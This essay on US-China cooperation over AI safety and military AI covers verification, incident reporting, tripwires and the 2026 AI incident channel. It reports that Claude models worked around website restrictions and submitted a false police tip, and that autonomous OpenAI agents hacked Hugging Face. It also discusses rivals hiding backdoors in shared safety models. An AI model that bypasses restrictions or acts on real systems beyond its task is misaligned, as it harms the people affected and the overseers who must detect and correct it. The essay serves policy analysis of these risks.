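Secrecy is most difficult to overcome when the AI systems are weapons. NSCAI opposed a ban on autonomous weapons partly because inspectors would need access to the weapons' code at short notice, which states are unlikely to allow. The commission wanted the Defense and Energy Departments to explore ways to show another country that a weapon works as intended without revealing how it operates. But its objection applies to treaties that limit what a state may have, and two militaries can follow the same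 testing procedure without showing each other their code.

### Trusting a rival's safety device

Pakistan suspected that American locks for nuclear weapons might contain a kill switch. A country offered AI safety software by a rival would reasonably have similar suspicions, since Danzig himself has spoken of planting exploits in an opponent's software.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival who helps to develop a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Openness gives these tools an advantage over nuclear locks, because no government would publish the design of a device inside its warheads.

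Openness helps less if the safety device is itself a trained AI model. People can read the source code of an ordinary program, but a trained model consists of a huge quantity of numbers, and a recipient cannot tell from them how the model will behave in every situation. A cautious government would rather take the method and train its own model. That mostly removes the backdoor problem, but the recipient needs enough skill to do the training, and the helper has to explain the method well enough for the recipient to reproduce it.

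### Who controls AI, and who knows when it fails

The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, whom the Stimson Center cites, observes that nuclear weapons, stealth aircraft and precision-guided munitions came out of closed government programs. They were expensive and hard to build, and had few uses outside defense, so governments could control who got them. Companies develop much of today's AI and sell it to the public. NSCAI calls AI algorithms "inherently transmissible" and expects makeshift autonomous weapons with commercial parts to be especially hard to control. On the 2021 panel, Horowitz explained his doubts about formal arms control for such a general technology, saying "it's not like we had arms control for electricity".

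Governments do have some control over the companies. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how Anthropic had to negotiate with the US administration before the administration accepted the release of its Fable 5 model, and had to demonstrate the classifiers that make the model refuse dangerous requests. But Leicht thinks this approach will never work for open-source models, which people can run and alter on their own computers. The US government could therefore make a rival some promises about the leading American laboratories, but very few about open-source models that people have already downloaded.

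A government also has to detect a failure before it can report it. A nuclear explosion is hard to miss, but an AI failure may look like an ordinary mistake or go unnoticed. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies and militaries don't disclose. CSET's *AI Accidents* recommends that policymakers make it easier to share information about accidents and near misses, and work with the private sector to learn when and how AI fails.

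A hidden failure would be particularly bad in a system that warns of nuclear attack. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated data because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. A government that trusted the algorithm completely might reduce the number of officers on watch, who would be most likely to catch a false alarm.

Governments could avoid this problem by limiting cooperation to systems that their armed forces operate. A defense ministry can order its units to keep logs and report malfunctions, and it can punish an officer who hides one. Control would then be roughly as good as it was over Soviet missiles, which was imperfect but good enough for an agreement. But the arrangement would not cover a commercial model that escapes its users' control and attacks a foreign network, which is close to the accident Danzig worried about in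 2025.

### What rivals could actually share

Ding's study of nuclear assistance suggests judging any candidate by how much tacit knowledge the recipient needs. A format for reporting incidents requires very little. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the parties would have to define an incident, decide how serious one must be to require a report, and settle what information goes to whom. All of this fits in a document that both sides could publish, though agreeing on the definitions could still take years for political reasons.

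A basic testing procedure is almost as simple. The Pentagon's directive requires further testing whenever a revision changes how an autonomous weapon operates, and any foreign officer can read and copy that rule. The United States has therefore already shared a safety practice with its rivals, much as it did when a Pentagon lawyer gave a public speech about nuclear safeguards in 1962. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research said on the CNAS panel that the directive drew a lot of international criticism, but publishing it was an important step toward transparency.

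A method built deep into a model is at the other extreme. Suppose American engineers found a way to train a model so that it could not act outside its orders. To reproduce the method, Chinese engineers might need to know about the training data, the model's design and many small choices that nobody had written down. By Ding's reasoning, sharing that knowledge would require people who already knew and trusted each other.

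Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. That is far more contact than American and Soviet weapons scientists had in 1962. But most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, and the contact is among professors rather than the engineers who put software into missiles.

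The most promising counterpart to a PAL may be the automated tripwire, which Vignard singled out among the commission's ideas. A tripwire is a limit that stops a system from escalating a conflict until a person approves. Unlike a lock on the weapon release, it restrains a system even when authorized users are operating it. The United States could share the principle, which is simple to explain, and keep the exact settings secret, as it did with early PALs. The settings would have to stay secret because an enemy who knew them could stay just below the limit. The weaknesses are that a rival could not easily check whether the tripwires were there, and that the person who approves may know only what the machine reports.

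Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for close encounters and met to discuss the ones that went badly. The new agreement would give militaries a forum for exchanging information about how they deploy systems that use machine learning, without requiring them to explain how those systems work inside. It could build on existing US-China talks on maritime incidents. Horowitz counts it as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that helps rivals avoid accidental war without limiting their arsenals. Another is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed. Such measures are more realistic than a treaty. Vignard thought in 2021 that binding UN rules on any kind of arms were unlikely.

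### Whether militaries would use safer AI more widely

Feaver worried that nuclear locks could encourage a state to keep its weapons at higher readiness, and this worry applies at least as strongly to AI. If a safety measure halves the chance that a system fails on any one mission, and the military responds by using the system on three times as many missions, the number of failures rises by half.

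Using a machine more often saves lives if it replaces people who make more mistakes. NSCAI says that mistaken identification is the leading cause of inadvertent attacks in combat, and that accurate target recognition could reduce it. This argument is much stronger for ordinary targeting, where a military can compare the machine's record with its soldiers' record, than for nuclear warning, where there is almost no record to compare and one failure could be catastrophic.

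The effect of a safety measure also depends on whether users overtrust the system. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people at first expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for its errors. Later, the technology may come to work better than they believe. A safety measure introduced during that first stage could do harm if it raised users' confidence more than the system's reliability.

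The kind of help one side gives the other matters, as it did with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Commanders have a reason to use AI in more places if they receive a device that makes it more dependable, whereas an honest record of failures would make them more hesitant. Sharing such a record also requires far less technical trust between the two sides.

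## What the United States and China have agreed on AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, the closest thing so far to the reporting system Danzig proposed. They have published almost nothing about how it will work. There is no sign that Danzig's report influenced them. The idea of a "red phone" for AI emergencies goes back at least to November 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, and Xi seemed serious about wanting one, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

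### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Four people who attended recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The two sides also seem to have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American team, under the National Security Council and the State Department, came to manage specific risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier climate talks. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments held no further official dialogue on AI for over two years.

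Talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) noted that American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and predicted that Chinese models would soon catch up.

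### The September agreement

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Bessent told reporters afterward that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their existing mechanism for trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*).

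Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the White House published a fact sheet on September 25. It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next meeting of the dialogue is to take place by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the wording does not limit the channel to machines that outperform people.

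China's statement matches in substance. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency, lists the same dialogue, with a round in November, and the same channel. But it calls the technology "artificial intelligence", although the White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference is harmless in itself, but the two governments have not settled on a name for the technology and will also have to agree on what counts as an incident.

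### What happened in November

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that officials held the round of talks due in November, or that it settled anything. They may have met without announcing it.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump told NBC after the meeting that both sides favored "minimum guardrails" but "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

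Bessent then said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go well beyond the 2024 statements, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the article mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel. Treating Bessent's version as a shared norm is risky until Beijing confirms it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

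### Who runs the channel and what would trigger an alert

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know who will operate the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The best clue is that it was negotiated by Bessent, who runs the Treasury, and He, who oversees economic policy. The channel may therefore end up with finance and trade officials, who have regular contact with each other but do not command networks or weapons.

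The armed forces appear to have separate arrangements. At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists apart from the AI channel. The military line would be the natural one to use if an autonomous naval drone rammed a foreign ship. It is less clear who should call whom if a company's model broke into the other country's military network, because the model's owner would be a civilian company and the victims would be soldiers.

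The threshold for an alert is just as uncertain. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of "serious incidents", while the Chinese statement refers only to "AI-related incidents". The narrowest of these descriptions might let a government stay silent about almost everything, while the broadest would require it to report every chatbot that gives bad advice. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said each side would warn about incidents involving its own models. That makes sense for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but a Chinese laboratory that has released a model for download can't see what people do with their copies.

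### How the agreement compares with Danzig's five instruments

| Instrument | What the two governments have agreed | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed reporting system | A channel for AI incidents | A published duty to use it, a threshold and a deadline |
| Shared controls | Nothing firm, though Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices | A control that one side has promised to give the other |
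| Joint contingency plan | Nothing public | Any agreed steps after an alert |
| Norm | The 2024 statements on nuclear weapons and, according to Bessent, a wider one on military decisions | Chinese confirmation of the wider norm |
| Treaty | Nothing | A binding text |

The reporting system is the most advanced of the five, but it is closer to the 1963 hotline than to the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which required notification. So far, the United States and China have agreed that they should be able to call each other about an AI incident, but they have not agreed to require such calls.

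Exchanging testing practices could become a modest shared safeguard, but the exchanges will probably stay general because neither side wants to give away its best techniques.

The largest gap is the lack of a contingency plan. Xinhua reports that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries, but nothing in its account suggests that the plan will cover accidents. Unofficial groups have gone further. In November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese participants met in Dubai, where they discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and worked through specific scenarios, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). Any contingency plan would need this kind of groundwork, but none of it binds either government.

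### A hypothetical accident

A recent accident shows what a channel could and couldn't do. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was treated as spam, and Anthropic judged the incidents' overall impact minimal. But detecting and reporting the tip took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

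Suppose the website had belonged to a Chinese provincial government and the false message had reported a chemical leak at a factory. Officials evacuate the area, find no leak and start looking for the sender.

The Chinese investigators would probably know about the incident before the American developer did. Within a day or two they might trace the message to American servers and see that the sender had worked around a restriction on the site, as an intruder would. The developer might not notice for weeks, and until it did, the United States could not use the channel to alert China. The channel could still help if the Chinese government used it to ask about the incident, as the 1971 agreement allows for unexplained nuclear incidents. Bessent has described the AI channel only as a way for the two sides to alert each other.

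If the developer finds the message in its records after three weeks, it then has to tell its own government, and it has reasons to hesitate, including embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore-based AI governance researcher, told Lim and Kok that the proposed mechanism lacks private-sector involvement. The United States could fix this without China's help by requiring developers to report any incident on a foreign government's systems within a day and telling them which office to call.

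American officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough for an alert. A false message probably qualifies if it causes a neighborhood to evacuate but not if someone deletes it as spam, and the developer may not know which happened. If the officials decide to report the incident, the channel promptly carries a message to someone in Beijing whose duty is to receive it.

Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe a message, sent three weeks after the event, saying that the false alarm was an accident. A government that had caused the alarm on purpose could send the same message. Danzig raised this problem in 2025 about an AI cyberattack that might or might not be deliberate. The developer's records could help, because they might show that the model was working on an unrelated test when it caused the false alarm. But the records would come from the suspect's side,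 and the developer may not want to reveal how it tests its models. The channel could carry these records, but only a joint contingency plan would settle beforehand which records the owner must hand over and how fast.

A plan matters even more for the response. Without one, Chinese officials could block the developer's traffic, publicly accuse the United States, or order a retaliatory cyberattack that American officials might mistake for an unprovoked one. A simple plan might require the developer to cut off the model's internet access at once, much as Anthropic suspended live access for all its internal evaluations. It might also let China defend its networks however it liked but require it to wait 72 hours before retaliating, while both sides examined the records.

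China could easily accept that delay after a false alarm about a factory, but it would be much less willing to wait if a model had shut down a power grid, when waiting could be dangerous and the public would demand an answer. A plan graded by severity would therefore tend to get the firmest promises of restraint for the accidents that matter least. That is a serious weakness, but the plan would still be useful because small accidents are likely to be more common, and each one that both sides handle as agreed makes the next explanation a little easier to believe.

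Larger accidents are already possible. In July 2026, about 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to Lim and Kok. If they had broken into a foreign ministry instead, its government would have had good reason to suspect an attack.

### Whether Beijing would answer

Skeptics can point to a poor record of communication in crises. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart, even though a direct telephone line had linked the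 two ministries since 2008.

Belgrade is the most worrying of these cases for the new channel, because the United States was calling about its own accident, which is what incident notification is for. A better phone line would probably not have helped. Officials may avoid a call because their leaders have not yet decided what to say, or refuse one to show anger. A written alert would partly solve this problem, since someone in Beijing could read it without committing the government to anything, but it would not make the reader believe it.

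Mistrust over AI itself is also high. On September 8 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. The United States tightened restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a display of close rapport, but the dispute remained unresolved.

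Each government also fears giving up an advantage. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Beijing has objected to safety measures that could keep it from catching up. An honest alert could also harm the country that sends it by revealing to a rival a model's weakness or an ability that its developer had kept secret.

Supporters reply that the channel doesn't require much trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only recognize that they share vulnerabilities. He argued that named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials make a more self-interested case that talks give Washington insight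 into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade Americans who think cooperation is a concession, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible.

Sun's argument is convincing for notification. A government loses little by receiving a warning it doubts, and it can still investigate for itself. The argument is weaker for a joint contingency plan, because a government that holds back retaliation is relying on the other side having told the truth.

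Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that AI safety involves many agencies with overlapping mandates, and suggests that their limited capacity could hold up U.S.-China dialogue sooner than strategic mistrust does. An alert that reaches the wrong ministry might be useless. The two governments could find such faults early by sending regular test messages and reporting minor incidents, much as Washington and Moscow kept their staff in practice with routine notices of missile launches.
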